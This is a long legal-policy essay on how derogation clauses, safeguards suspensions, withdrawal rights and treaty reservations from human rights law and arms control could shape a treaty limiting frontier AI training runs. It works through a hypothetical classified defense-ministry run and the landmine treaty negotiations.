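*Emergency and Escape* (2011) compared data on derogations and states of emergency around the world from 1976 to 2007. It found that stable democracies, and countries whose courts can effectively check the executive, were the most likely to derogate. Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss argue that a notice gives a government time and legal leeway, because it assures voters, judges and interest groups that the restrictions are lawful and temporary. Governments that face little domestic scrutiny have less reason to file one. Some states derogated repeatedly, often giving little information about what they had suspended.

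Filing a notice may not make a government behave better. *Do Governments Mean Business When They Derogate?* (Neumayer, 2013) found that autocracies committed more violations during notified emergencies, including of rights they could not lawfully suspend, while democracies showed no clear increase. The most likely explanation is that domestic institutions restrain governments and can use a notice to do so. If so, notices would restrain governments less under an AI treaty, because courts and voters usually know little about classified programs, even in democracies.

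Governments also avoid derogating when they have an easier option. As of the 2023 guide, no party to the European convention had derogated for a military operation abroad, although many had taken part in such operations. Some governments argued that the convention did not apply there. In a 2014 case about a man British forces captured in Iraq, the European court read the right to liberty in light of the laws of war, so Britain needed no derogation to intern prisoners. Governments would probably file few derogation notices under an AI treaty that also excluded defense from its scope, because defense ministries would rely on the exclusion.

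### Why an escape clause needs a cost

Rosendorff and Milner (2001) studied a similar problem in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*. Governments that sign a trade agreement do not know when a domestic industry will demand protection. An escape clause lets them grant it temporarily and then return to the agreement, which makes the agreement easier to reach and more likely to last. But the clause works only if using it carries a penalty. Under trade rules, for example, a government that raises a tariff may have to compensate its partners.

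In a simplified model, let *b* be a government's benefit from escaping the agreement for one period, *k* its loss from using the clause, and *L* its loss from openly breaking the agreement. The government gains from using the clause when *b* > *k*, and prefers the clause to an open breach when *k* < *L*. If *k* is close to zero, the government will escape whenever compliance is even slightly inconvenient. If *k* is greater than *L*, the clause is useless, because the government loses less by breaking the agreement.

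Trading partners can usually see a tariff, but other countries may not see a training run. If *p* is the probability that they discover a secret breach, the expected loss from cheating is *p* × *L*, and a government will prefer the clause only when

*k* < *p* × *L*

Suppose that a government would lose 100 units if an unreported run were discovered, and that the chance of discovery is 10 percent. The government would then use the clause only if doing so lost it less than 10 units, including whatever it loses by revealing that the program exists. If better monitoring raised the chance to 60 percent, the clause could impose losses of up to 60 units and would deter many more unnecessary uses. A derogation clause in an AI treaty would therefore depend on the treaty's ability to detect unreported runs.

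### Nuclear fuel for submarines

Arms control has a closer precedent for suspending inspections, one that does not require an emergency. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection, on nuclear material in peaceful activities. But the NPT does not forbid these states to power warships with nuclear reactors, so paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement (INFCIRC/153, 1972) lets a state withdraw material from safeguards for a military use that the treaty permits.

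The state must tell the agency about the activity and confirm that it does not conflict with any promise to keep the material in peaceful use. It must also confirm that it will not use the material in nuclear weapons while safeguards are suspended. The two sides then agree on an arrangement that specifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances of the suspension. The state must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material and of any exports. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

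The military activity can stay secret. The agency must agree to the timing, procedures and reporting, but under the paragraph its agreement shall not involve "approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". A government could therefore report how much uranium a submarine carries without revealing the reactor's design or the submarine's patrol route.

By 2025 no state had completed such an arrangement. Canada considered nuclear submarines in the 1980s but canceled the plan. Australia, which intends to acquire them with American and British help, opened talks with the IAEA in 2023. It is due to receive sealed, already fueled reactors and has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel for the program. Brazil, which is developing its own submarine and makes its own fuel, opened talks in 2022. Its safeguards agreement, which also covers Argentina, refers to "special procedures"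 for naval propulsion. Australia and Brazil were still negotiating in 2025.

The main legal difficulty is deciding where the military activity begins. If it begins only when the fuel is inside the submarine, inspectors can follow the uranium through enrichment and manufacture. If it includes fuel production, they cannot follow a much larger part of the process. The question matters more for Brazil than for Australia, which will not make the fuel. Critics also worry about the precedent, because a less trusted government could use a naval reactor program to keep highly enriched uranium away from inspectors. Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it planned to develop naval reactors.

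Paragraph 14 separates facts that a government must report from facts that it may keep secret, and an AI treaty could usefully do the same. The amount of computation in a training run would correspond to the quantity of uranium. But the comparison fails once the run is over, because a model, unlike uranium, can be copied. A ministry can return one copy to civilian oversight and keep another on a classified network.

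### Withdrawal for "supreme interests"

Many arms control treaties let a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its "supreme interests". The party must give notice and explain the events. The clause resembles a self-judging exception because the party decides for itself whether its interests are in jeopardy, but withdrawal ends all of the party's duties under the treaty once the notice period is over.

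The United States used such a clause in 2001 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defenses against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush said the treaty prevented the country from protecting itself against missile attacks by terrorists and hostile states. The withdrawal took effect six months later, in 2002. The NPT requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in 1993 but suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. Many other parties do not recognize this withdrawal.

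Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a similar clause for a treaty that caps the computation used in training. The proposed notice period is four months, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken. The aim is to let the parties respond if a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build. If no such country existed, Finke would leave the clause out, partly because governments have used such clauses in controversial ways.

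If the defense ministry's 100-day run began on the day of the notice, a four-month notice period would keep the whole run within the treaty, while a three-month period would leave out about the last ten days. Neither period would cover the ministry's next run. Full withdrawal is excessive for a government that wants to conceal a single program, although several European states left the landmine treaty in 2025 to regain the use of one kind of weapon.

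| | Human rights derogation | INFCIRC/153, paragraph 14 | Supreme-interests withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | An emergency that threatens the life of the nation | A permitted military use of nuclear material | Extraordinary events, as the state judges them |
| Timing of notice | Promptly, sometimes after the measure | Before safeguards stop | Usually three or six months ahead |
| What stays in force | Core rights and everything not suspended | Safeguards on other material, and reports on quantity and composition | Nothing, once the notice period ends |
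| Outside check | Courts or the UN Human Rights Committee | The IAEA agrees to procedures but not to the use | Usually none |
| Return to full duties | When the measures end | When the material returns to peaceful use | Only if the state rejoins |

### A model clause

A derogation clause for the hypothetical treaty on training runs could combine the emergency test from human rights law with the limited disclosure of paragraph 14:

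1. In a war or other emergency that threatens the life of the nation, a party may postpone inspections of a training run, and withhold details of that run, to the extent strictly required by the emergency.
2. No party may suspend the duty to test a model before use, or any duty in this article.
3. Before the run begins, the party shall notify the treaty's secretariat of the duties it is suspending, the expected duration, the maximum computation and, in general terms, the reasons. It need not disclose the location of the run or the purpose of the model. The secretariat shall inform all parties within two days.
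4. A derogation ends after 90 days or when the run reaches 10^26 FLOP, whichever comes first. The party may renew it once for 90 days, with new reasons. Beyond 180 days of derogation in any two years, it needs the consent of two-thirds of the other parties.
5. A standing panel shall decide within 14 days whether the party has met these conditions. If it has not, the derogation ends.
6. The party shall preserve its records and, within 60 days after the derogation ends, supply the missing details and admit inspectors.

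Paragraph 5 goes further than the good-faith review that tribunals apply to self-judging exceptions, because the panel could decide for itself whether the emergency was real and the secrecy necessary. Paragraph 6 provides the deterrent that Rosendorff and Milner's theory requires. The government can delay an inspection but cannot avoid it, so it gains less from a derogation it doesn't need. The parties would still need to agree on limits to what inspectors could see, which a later section describes.

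### The classified run in peace and war

In peacetime, the defense ministry could not use this clause for its run of about 5×10^25 FLOP. Competition with a rival's AI program would not by itself threaten the organized life of the community, even if it worried the government a great deal. The ministry would have to give full notice of the run, test the model and admit inspectors.

The result would change if another country had invaded. The government could file a notice the day before the run began, stating that it was at war, that it would delay inspections for 90 days and that the run would stay below 10^26 FLOP. It would not have to reveal the data center's location, which the enemy might use to bomb it. The panel would probably accept this, but it might not accept a refusal to provide information of no use to the enemy, such as a general description of the safety tests.

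The derogation would run out on day 90, when the ministry had used about 4.5×10^25 FLOP, so the ministry would need one renewal for the last ten days. It would also have to test the finished model before using it, even during the war. Some governments would refuse to sign a treaty with that condition. But testing is the duty that bears most directly on whether the model is dangerous, and the ministry could keep the results secret until the derogation ended.

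### Long emergencies, secret notices and fast runs

A war can easily outlast the 180 days. If Ukraine had needed a continuous derogation from the day of the full-scale invasion, it would have used them up before the end of August 2022. Any extension would then have depended on the votes of other governments, some of which might be friendly to Russia or reluctant to take sides. Automatic renewal would avoid that danger, but judging by the Ukrainian notices, renewal can become routine. One compromise is to let the panel approve further extensions, since its members would at least have to give reasons. But a government that expected the panel to refuse an extension during a long war might withdraw from the agreement.

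In human rights law, the main purpose of notifying all parties is publicity. In an AI treaty, an enemy could learn from the notice that a large military run was about to begin. The drafters could let the secretariat keep the notice confidential, as the IAEA may have to do with some information about naval fuel. Governments would then risk less by using the clause, and more of them might use it honestly. But other parties could not challenge a derogation they did not know about, so the panel would have to review every notice on its own initiative. The secretariat could also publish the number of derogations each year without naming the countries.

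If a government doubts that the secretariat can keep a secret, it may prefer to cheat. If cheating had only a 10 percent chance of being discovered, almost any disclosure would seem worse. No drafting can solve this, because the clause affects only whether a government escapes its obligations openly or secretly, and the appeal of secrecy depends mostly on how well other countries can detect large data centers.

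Speed is the easiest of these problems to address in the text. The twelve-day delay that the European court accepted would be too long for a training run. In that time, the ministry's 15,000 chips would complete about 6×10^24 FLOP, or 12 percent of the run. With ten times as many chips and the same efficiency, the ministry could finish the whole run in ten days, before anyone received notice. The model clause therefore requires advance notice and limits computation as well as time. A cluster of 150,000 chips would reach the 10^26 FLOP ceiling on its twentieth day, long before the 90 days were over.

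The same cluster could complete about 7×10^25 FLOP during the panel's 14-day review. If the panel then rejected the derogation, the ministry would already have a model trained with seven times the computation that triggers the treaty's duties. The drafters could require the ministry to wait for the decision, which would delay training by two weeks in wartime. Or they could let the ministry start training immediately but forbid it to use the model until the panel had ruled.

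## Reservations, understandings and bans on reservations

A reservation lets one government change how a treaty applies to it when it joins, whereas a derogation clause lets every party depart from the treaty on the same negotiated terms. For example, a government that opposed the model clause's duty to test even in wartime might sign the treaty but reserve the right to skip that test. Whether the reservation would work depends on what the treaty permits and how the other parties respond.

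### The object and purpose test

Articles 19 to 23 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties deal with reservations. A state must make a reservation in writing when it joins a treaty, and must confirm at ratification any reservation it made at signature. It can withdraw a reservation at any time without anyone's consent, but ordinarily it cannot add one later. Bolivia got around the rule against late reservations by leaving the main UN drug treaty, with effect from 2012, and rejoining a year later with a reservation for the traditional chewing of coca leaf.

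The test of compatibility with a treaty's object and purpose comes from a dispute over the Genocide Convention. The UN Secretary-General had followed the League of Nations' practice, under which a reservation was valid only if no other party objected. The Soviet Union and others then signed the Genocide Convention with reservations, mainly to an article that sends disputes to the ICJ, and some governments objected.

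*Reservations to the Convention on Genocide*, a 1951 advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice, held by seven votes to five that a state could become a party even if some other parties objected to its reservation, provided the reservation was compatible with the convention's object and purpose. The judges reasoned that the drafters wanted as many states as possible to join, so an objection to a minor reservation should not keep a state out. But they also reasoned that the drafters would not have sacrificed the convention's main aim to "a vain desire to secure as many participants as possible". The opinion also held that a treaty's silence about reservations does not amount to a ban.

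The Court left each party to apply the test "individually and from its own standpoint". One government may therefore treat a reserving state as a party while another does not. The judges acknowledged this disadvantage and said that an article on reservations would have avoided it.

Part of the International Court of Justice's reasoning on reservations to the Genocide Convention does not carry over well to arms control. The Court allowed flexibility because the parties to that convention share a common interest and have no individual ones at stake, so there was no balance of advantages to preserve. A government that limits its weapons usually does so because its rivals accept the same limits. The Vienna Convention partly allows for this by requiring every party to accept a reservation if only a few states negotiated the treaty and each agreed to it on condition that the whole treaty would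 apply among all of them. A frontier AI treaty among five or six governments might qualify, but one open to the whole world probably would not.

### What an objection achieves

An objection to a reservation often has little effect. Suppose country A joins a treaty with a reservation excluding inspections, and country B objects. Unless B clearly says otherwise, the treaty still enters into force between them without the inspection article, just as it would if B had accepted the reservation.

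The choice between accepting a reservation and objecting to it matters more when the reservation changes a duty without removing it. If the treaty requires A to admit inspectors within two days and A reserves the right to take thirty, B gets inspections within thirty days if it accepts the reservation and none if it objects. B can also refuse any treaty relations with A, but a government worried about A's programs would rarely want to, because it would lose all its treaty rights against A, including the right to be notified of training runs.

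### Invalid reservations and disguised ones

The Vienna Convention does not explain what happens when a state makes a reservation that the rules forbid. The International Law Commission began work on reservations in 1993 and finished in 2011 with a 630-page document. Pellet, its main author, says the status of a state that has made such a reservation was among the most debated issues. The guidelines, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2011 Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (2011), are not binding, but they are the most detailed statement of the law.

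Under the guidelines, an invalid reservation has no legal effect, even if other parties have accepted it. The state that made it is presumed to be bound by the whole treaty, but may declare at any time that it does not intend to be bound without the reservation. If a body that monitors the treaty finds the reservation invalid, the state should make any such declaration within twelve months. This compromise respects the principle that no state is bound without its consent, but it also lets a government wait to see whether anyone challenges its reservation before deciding whether it is a party.

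Often nobody with authority challenges a doubtful reservation. Other parties, courts and monitoring bodies may all assess one, but only a court or other body with the power to make binding decisions can legally bind the states concerned. The International Law Commission therefore encouraged governments to discuss doubtful reservations with the states that made them. The United Nations' *Reservations to Treaties* includes a draft recommendation expressing concern at "the large number of reservations that appear incompatible" with the legal limits.

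Under the guide, a reservation to an article on monitoring or dispute settlement is not in itself incompatible with the treaty unless the article is essential to the treaty's reason for existing, or the treaty's very purpose is to put the monitoring system into effect. The ICJ has upheld reservations to its own jurisdiction under the Genocide Convention, and in 2025 it dropped Sudan's case against the United Arab Emirates because of such a reservation. The University of Birmingham's *From Rwanda to Sudan* questions whether these reservations are lawful simply because many states have made them.

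A government can also call a reservation an understanding. Under the guidelines, if a treaty forbids reservations, a statement is presumed not to be a reservation, but it counts as one if it purports to exclude or change a duty. The rules on reservations also apply when a state makes its consent conditional on a particular reading of the text.

Australia, Britain and Canada declared, when they joined the landmine treaty, that their troops would not break it merely by taking part in joint operations with forces that use mines. The treaty forbids a party to "assist" anyone in prohibited activity but does not define the word, so the declarations can pass as interpretations, although they also protect a valuable military relationship. A declaration exempting mines laid by special forces would have been a reservation, whatever it was called.

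A genuine understanding has a weaker legal effect than a reservation. It may influence how a court interprets the treaty, but other parties' silence does not imply that they agree with it.

### The Geneva Protocol

The 1925 Geneva Protocol shows how far reservations can change a treaty. Its parties accept a ban on using poison gas in war and extend the ban to bacteriological weapons. It is barely a page long, has no clause on reservations, and does not restrict the production or storage of the weapons.

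France set the pattern for reservations when it ratified the Geneva Protocol in May 1926. According to NTI, France declared that the Protocol bound it only toward other parties, and would cease to bind it toward any enemy whose armed forces or allies did not observe the ban. The Federation of American Scientists' list of parties, *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating*, records the same two conditions for the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom. The United States joined only in 1975, with a narrower reservation that allowed retaliation with chemical weapons but not biological ones.

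Koplow (1995), in *How Do We Get Rid of These Things?*, describes these reservations as turning a ban on use into something closer to a promise not to use the weapons first. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, places more weight on the original text, in which the parties agree to be bound "as between themselves". On this reading, the Protocol already allowed a party to retaliate in kind and did not protect outsiders, such as colonies or insurgent groups. The reservations mostly made this explicit.

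The reservations added to the text by mentioning allies, which let a government claim the right to use gas against an enemy that had never used it, if that enemy's ally had. In a war between two large alliances, a single violation could then lead to the use of gas on every front.

The right to retaliate also gave governments a reason to keep chemical arsenals, since a state cannot retaliate in kind without a stockpile. Weapons kept for retaliation look the same as weapons kept for first use. The reservations therefore made it harder to extend the ban on use to possession, although the military value of the weapons was probably the greater obstacle.

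The biological and chemical weapons treaties of 1972 and 1993 closed this gap. Each party promises "never under any circumstances" to do what the treaty forbids, so another state's violation does not release it. Most parties to the Protocol have since withdrawn their reservations. NTI's *Geneva Protocol* lists 23 states that have not, including China, Israel, North Korea, Syria and the United States.

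For most of the 23, the old reservation no longer permits anything, because a reservation changes a state's duties only under the treaty it is attached to. The United States and China are bound by the later treaties despite their reservations to the earlier one. The reservations matter more for Israel, which has signed but not ratified the chemical weapons treaty, and for North Korea, which has done neither. But most lawyers now consider the ban on use customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have joined. The UN General Assembly's *Measures to uphold the authority of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2024) called on the remaining states to withdraw their reservations.

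### Silence and bans in later treaties

The NPT has no clause on reservations either, but understandings have played a larger part in its history. The treaty forbids the nuclear powers to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. The United States kept nuclear weapons in allied European countries and planned for allied forces to use some of them in a war. It told its allies that the treaty did not cover weapons that stayed under American control, and that it would no longer apply once there was a decision to go to war. American officials showed this reading to the Soviet Union, which did not challenge it, before the treaty opened for signature. The allies joined without needing a reservation, although critics still argue that the arrangement breaks the treaty.

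Negotiators of later treaties more often banned reservations. The 1993 chemical weapons treaty forbids reservations to its articles and allows them to its annexes only if they are compatible with the treaty's object and purpose (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Article XXII Reservations*). Article XV of the nuclear test ban forbids reservations to the articles and annexes but allows compatible ones to a protocol that details monitoring (Centre for International Law, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, 1996). The landmine treaty and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons forbid reservations to their articles.

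| Treaty | Reservations | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | No clause | Most states, many at first with reservations |
| NPT, 1968 | No clause | All but four states |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | None to articles; compatible ones to annexes | 193 parties, including the United States, Russia and China |
| Test ban, 1996 | None to articles or annexes; compatible ones to the protocol | Not in force |
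| Landmines, 1997 | None | Many states, but not the United States, Russia or China |
| Nuclear ban, 2017 | None | No nuclear-armed state |

These bans make arms control easier to verify. The United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* lists 193 parties to the chemical weapons treaty. If each party could exempt one laboratory, inspectors would have to work around 193 exemptions, and the exempt laboratories would be the obvious places to cheat.

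A ban on reservations may also keep some states out of a treaty, but the evidence is mixed. The US Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* records that the treaty is still not in force.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids reservations to its articles. It cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and several, including the United States, have not. The Chemical Weapons Convention also forbids reservations to its articles, but nearly every state has joined it. This may be because Washington and Moscow had already agreed to destroy most of their chemical stockpiles by the time the convention opened for signature in 1993, whereas the nuclear powers had no intention of giving up their nuclear weapons.

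### How a ban can fail at home

The US Senate approved the chemical weapons treaty on April 24, 1997, by 74 votes to 26, and attached 28 conditions. One of them directly challenged Article XXII, the treaty's ban on reservations. According to an American analysis of the test ban treaty published by the Federation of American Scientists, the president had to certify that the United States had told all other parties that the Senate reserved its constitutional right to approve the chemical weapons treaty with reservations.

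The Senate did not label any of its conditions a reservation to an article. Most were instructions to the president, such as requirements to report to Congress. But one barred sending samples collected in the United States to laboratories abroad. The US government repeated that condition when it ratified the treaty and tied it to the verification annex, where reservations are allowed if they are compatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

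Congress went further in the law that put the treaty into effect, which it passed in October 1998. The law has three main limits:

- The president may refuse an inspection of any facility in the United States if it may threaten national security. The treaty gives governments no such right, even for challenge inspections, which one party requests because it suspects another of cheating.
- Samples may not leave the country for analysis. Inspectors can still use approved American laboratories, but they would then depend on the country they were investigating.
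- Companies need not report mixtures containing less than 80 percent of certain industrial chemicals that can also serve as weapons or as ingredients for them. In 2000 the treaty's members set the threshold at 30 percent, so a plant making a 50 percent mixture might have to be declared in another country but not in the United States.

The limit on samples is the easiest to defend legally, because it concerns an annex. Other parties could still argue that it undermines verification, but they would have to show that it conflicts with the treaty's purpose. The power to refuse inspections is much harder to defend, because a refusal that the treaty did not permit would be a breach even if American law allowed it.

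Other governments have had little chance to object. The rules on reservations apply to statements made on joining a treaty, so a statute does not start the twelve-month period for objections. Other governments can complain of a breach when a president turns inspectors away. By 2025 no party had requested a challenge inspection, so the most serious conflict between the law and the treaty remained untested.

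Critics warned that other governments would copy the American limits, and some have named India as one that did. There is little evidence that the practice became widespread, although a restriction in a domestic statute attracts less attention than a formal reservation. Many governments made statements when they joined the treaty, and the organization that carries out its inspections has collected them (OPCW, 2015). Many of these statements concern unrelated political matters, so a statement alone does not show that a government was trying to avoid a duty.

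### The AI convention's reservations clause

The Council of Europe's AI convention permits only one reservation. Under Articles 33 and 34, a federal state may adjust its obligations to fit the division of powers between its central government and its regions, as long as the convention still applies to the central government. The reservation therefore does not exempt a defense ministry, which is normally part of the central government.

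Governments that cannot make reservations have a reason to demand exclusions in the text. The guide lists a clause limiting a treaty's scope as an alternative to reservations that can produce comparable results. The AI convention fits this pattern, with a near-total ban on reservations and broad exclusions for defense and national security. But the ban probably did not cause the defense exclusion, which the drafters took from the Council of Europe's founding Statute. It is more plausible that the ban influenced the national security clause, though the drafting history does not establish a link.

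Other treaties ban reservations without broadly excluding defense. The chemical weapons treaty has no general defense exemption, but it allows military uses of toxic chemicals that do not depend on their toxicity as a method of warfare. The landmine and nuclear ban treaties have no general defense exemption either, and several military powers stayed out. A government that cannot make a reservation may instead seek an exclusion, refuse to join, or limit the treaty through domestic law, as Congress did.

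Allowing reservations can produce narrower exemptions than writing an exclusion into the treaty itself. The European Convention on Human Rights permits reservations to particular provisions but not ones of a general character. When France ratified the convention in 1974, it made a reservation to protect its system of military discipline from the articles on liberty and fair trial. That exemption applied to one country and a specific set of rules, whereas the AI convention's defense exclusion applies to every party, including those that never asked for it.

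A reservation is also easier to remove than an exclusion. A government can withdraw its own reservation without the other parties' consent, as most parties to the Geneva Protocol eventually did, but narrowing an exclusion requires an amendment. However, a powerful state's reservation may encourage its rivals to make the same one. The combined effect could be almost as broad as an exclusion, with more confusion about which obligations apply between which states.

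### A defense reservation for the classified run

Suppose the hypothetical treaty on training runs has no clause on reservations. When the government joins, it declares that it does not accept the notification, testing and inspection duties for national defense runs. The defense ministry later begins its run of about 5×10^25 FLOP without notifying anyone.

The reservation is valid only if it is compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Under the guide, it is incompatible if it affects an essential element of the treaty in a way that undermines the treaty's reason for existing. A court would look first at the text, including the title and preamble. If the preamble's stated aim is to protect consumers from unsafe commercial products, the reservation might be valid. If the aim is to prevent disasters caused by powerful models, the reservation should be invalid, because a model that evades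 human control is dangerous regardless of who trained it.

A narrower reservation would have a better chance of being valid. The government could accept notification and testing but postpone inspections of listed military sites for 60 days. Other parties would still know about the run, and inspectors would still arrive after the delay. A reservation that excluded inspections altogether is harder to judge, since reservations about monitoring are not automatically invalid. It would probably be invalid if the other duties could not be checked without inspections. A reservation that applied wherever "national security requires" would be too vague for other parties to tell what it covered.

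If the broad reservation is invalid, the government is presumed to be bound in full, and the secret run is a breach. But a monitoring body may need years to reach that conclusion. The government then has twelve months to declare that it does not intend to be bound without its reservation, and the ministry could complete three more 100-day runs in that period.

If the reservation is valid, reciprocity creates further gaps. Parties that accept it need not notify the reserving government of their own defense runs or admit its inspectors to them. But each party owes the duty to test to all the others and cannot sensibly suspend it toward one country, so the other parties would still have to test their military models while the reserving state did not. This would give them a reason to object or to make similar reservations.

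A ban on reservations would rule out this approach, and the government could not avoid the ban by declaring that it "understands" the term "training run" to mean a civilian run. Its ordinary meaning is broader, so the declaration would be a prohibited reservation. The government might have more success following the American example and passing a law that lets its president turn inspectors away from classified data centers. The law would not excuse a breach, but using it would still keep inspectors out until the run ended.

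The drafters could instead permit one specified reservation and forbid all others, as in the AI convention. The reservation might allow a government to withhold the location of a defense run and delay inspection, but not to avoid notification or testing. It could also expire unless renewed, as reservations to the Council of Europe's 1999 criminal law convention on corruption do after three years. Each government would then have to decide regularly whether it still needed the exemption, without the other parties having to agree on an amendment.

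## Exemption demands in the landmine and cluster munitions treaties

The landmine and cluster munitions treaties both forbid reservations, so a government that wanted an exemption had to get it written into the text. The United States asked for one in September 1997, at the conference that completed the landmine treaty, and the other governments refused. In 2008 many of the same governments negotiated the cluster munitions treaty and made two accommodations of this kind.

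An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on, touches or comes near it. A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that scatters smaller explosives called submunitions. Submunitions that fail to explode on landing can kill people years later, as mines can.

### Depth and participation

Most states comply with most treaties. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argue that this is often because governments write treaties that require little change. They measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States have more to gain from cheating on a deeper treaty, so it usually needs stronger enforcement.

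The same reasoning applies to membership. A government that would have to change more has more reason to stay out, so negotiators may have to choose between a strict treaty with fewer members and a looser one with more. In a simple model, if members would account for a share *s* of some harmful activity without the treaty, and the treaty prevents a fraction *d* of that activity, it removes *s* × *d* of the world total.

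If a strict treaty's members account for 40 percent of the activity and the treaty prevents 90 percent of their share, it removes 36 percent of the total. A looser treaty whose members account for 90 percent of the activity, but which prevents only 30 percent of their share, removes 27 percent. If the strict treaty's members accounted for only 10 percent of the activity, it would remove 9 percent, less than the looser treaty. The model leaves out any effect on non-members, who may copy the members' restraint or take over the activity the members give up.

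### The American demands in Oslo

Governments had tried to restrict mines through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus. When those talks fell short of a ban in 1996, Canada invited governments to sign a separate treaty by the end of 1997, and Austria wrote the drafts. The final conference opened in Oslo on September 1. Its rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority, and only governments that had endorsed a comprehensive ban could vote. *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997) reports that 90 states took part fully and 32 came as observers.

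The United States announced only on August 18 that it would join the Ottawa Process. Leklem reported at the time, in *U.S. To Join 'Ottawa Process'; Will Seek Changes to Treaty*, that it wanted an exception for Korea and a narrower definition of a mine. It also sought more time to comply and a right to withdraw if attacked. The Institute for Policy Studies describes the American amendments as a package that the other countries had to accept whole.

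The exception proposed for Korea covered "activities in support of a United Nations command or its successor" where such a command had concluded an armistice, but it did not name the country. This account comes from *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* by Maslen and Herby (1998), who both took part in the conference for the International Committee of the Red Cross. President Clinton gave the military argument in a speech on September 17, *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters* (1997). He said that about 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced a North Korean army of one million, 27 miles from Seoul. Mines would slow an attack until reinforcements arrived, he said, and they lay in a marked zone where no civilians lived.

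Some soldiers disagreed. James Hollingsworth, a retired American general who had designed the strategy for defending Seoul, told The Christian Science Monitor (*World Corners US on Land Mine Pact*) that an attacker could easily clear the mines with explosives and artillery. He considered them "more or less a nuisance".

The American delegation eventually dropped its demand for the Korea exception and asked for the right to postpone some duties for nine years. The treaty already gave each party ten years to clear mined land, so The Spokesman-Review calculated that full compliance could have taken 19 years. Japan also wanted a right to defer. The conference considered a transition period open to every state, but the United States considered the proposed version insufficient, and the conference did not adopt it.

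Some American weapons scatter anti-tank mines with antipersonnel mines, which stop soldiers from clearing the anti-tank mines by hand. The Ottawa treaty permits anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, which set off the mine if someone tampers with it. The device must be part of the mine, linked or attached to it, or placed under it. The United States proposed adding the words "or near", which would have permitted three of its systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*. Other delegations asked what "near" meant, and one negotiator compared the proposal to mislabeling.

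Clinton complained that the treaty allowed other countries' anti-tank systems but not the American ones. He pointed out that the American mines destroyed themselves after a short time, and that of thousands tested, only one had self-destructed late, by an hour. The complaint about unequal treatment had some merit, since the definition suited the designs that other armies owned. But the proposed wording did not require self-destruction, so it would also have protected mines that stayed dangerous for decades.

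Austria's first draft of the landmine treaty let a party withdraw on 90 days' notice if its supreme interests were in jeopardy. Some governments wanted no right to withdraw at all, because a party would be most likely to use it during a war, when civilians most needed the ban. The final text is close to the opposite of what the United States had requested. It requires six months' notice, and if the party is in an armed conflict when the six months end, its withdrawal takes effect only after the conflict is over.

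### Why the majority refused

African states made up about a third of the full participants and stayed united, so no concession they opposed could have won a two-thirds majority. Several of them, including Angola and Mozambique, were among the most heavily mined countries in the world, and they wanted an immediate ban without exceptions. The conference never held a vote, because the United States could see that it would lose.

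Delegates also doubted that concessions would achieve much. Velin reports that they did not expect China or Russia to sign any clear ban, however much the conference weakened the text for the United States. Concessions would therefore have brought in one more major power, and other governments had requests too. One state asked for a right to use mines "under exceptional circumstances for its national security". Australia proposed to exempt mines whose effects could be limited to combatants, although no such mine was known to exist. Several delegations tried to lift the ban on reservations during armed conflict. The conference rejected all these proposals.

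The negotiators did allow some flexibility. A party that cannot clear its mined land in ten years can ask the other parties for up to ten more, and can ask again. Each party may also keep mines for training people to find and clear them, but only "the minimum number absolutely necessary". These provisions apply to every party and serve the treaty's aims, whereas the American proposals would have let mines be kept for combat.

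Some states have stretched even the training exemption. In 1997 several governments understood it to allow one or two thousand mines. *Landmine Monitor 2025* (ICBL-CMC, 2025), the yearly survey by the main campaign against these weapons, reports that Bangladesh and Finland each kept more than 12,000.

On September 17 Clinton announced that he could not sign. The other negotiating states adopted the text the next day, and 122 states signed it that December. China, India, Iran, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, the United States and both Koreas stayed out. American officials argued that the countries still uncommitted that autumn accounted for at least half of the world's past antipersonnel mine activity. If so, full compliance by the members would have directly addressed at most half of the problem.

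### Production, stockpiles and use

The treaty took effect in March 1999. By 2025, 94 parties had finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in total. ICBL-CMC still listed twelve states as producers or potential producers, all outside the treaty, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively making or developing mines. Human Rights Watch (2024) credited the treaty with a fall in production and a virtual end to transfers between countries.

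Compliance was good but not complete. Greece missed its 2008 deadline for destroying its stockpile, Ukraine missed its 2010 deadline, and both still held mines in 2025. Thailand accused Cambodia, another party, of laying new mines along their border that year, which Cambodia denied. Armed groups, which cannot join the treaty, used mines in ten member states.

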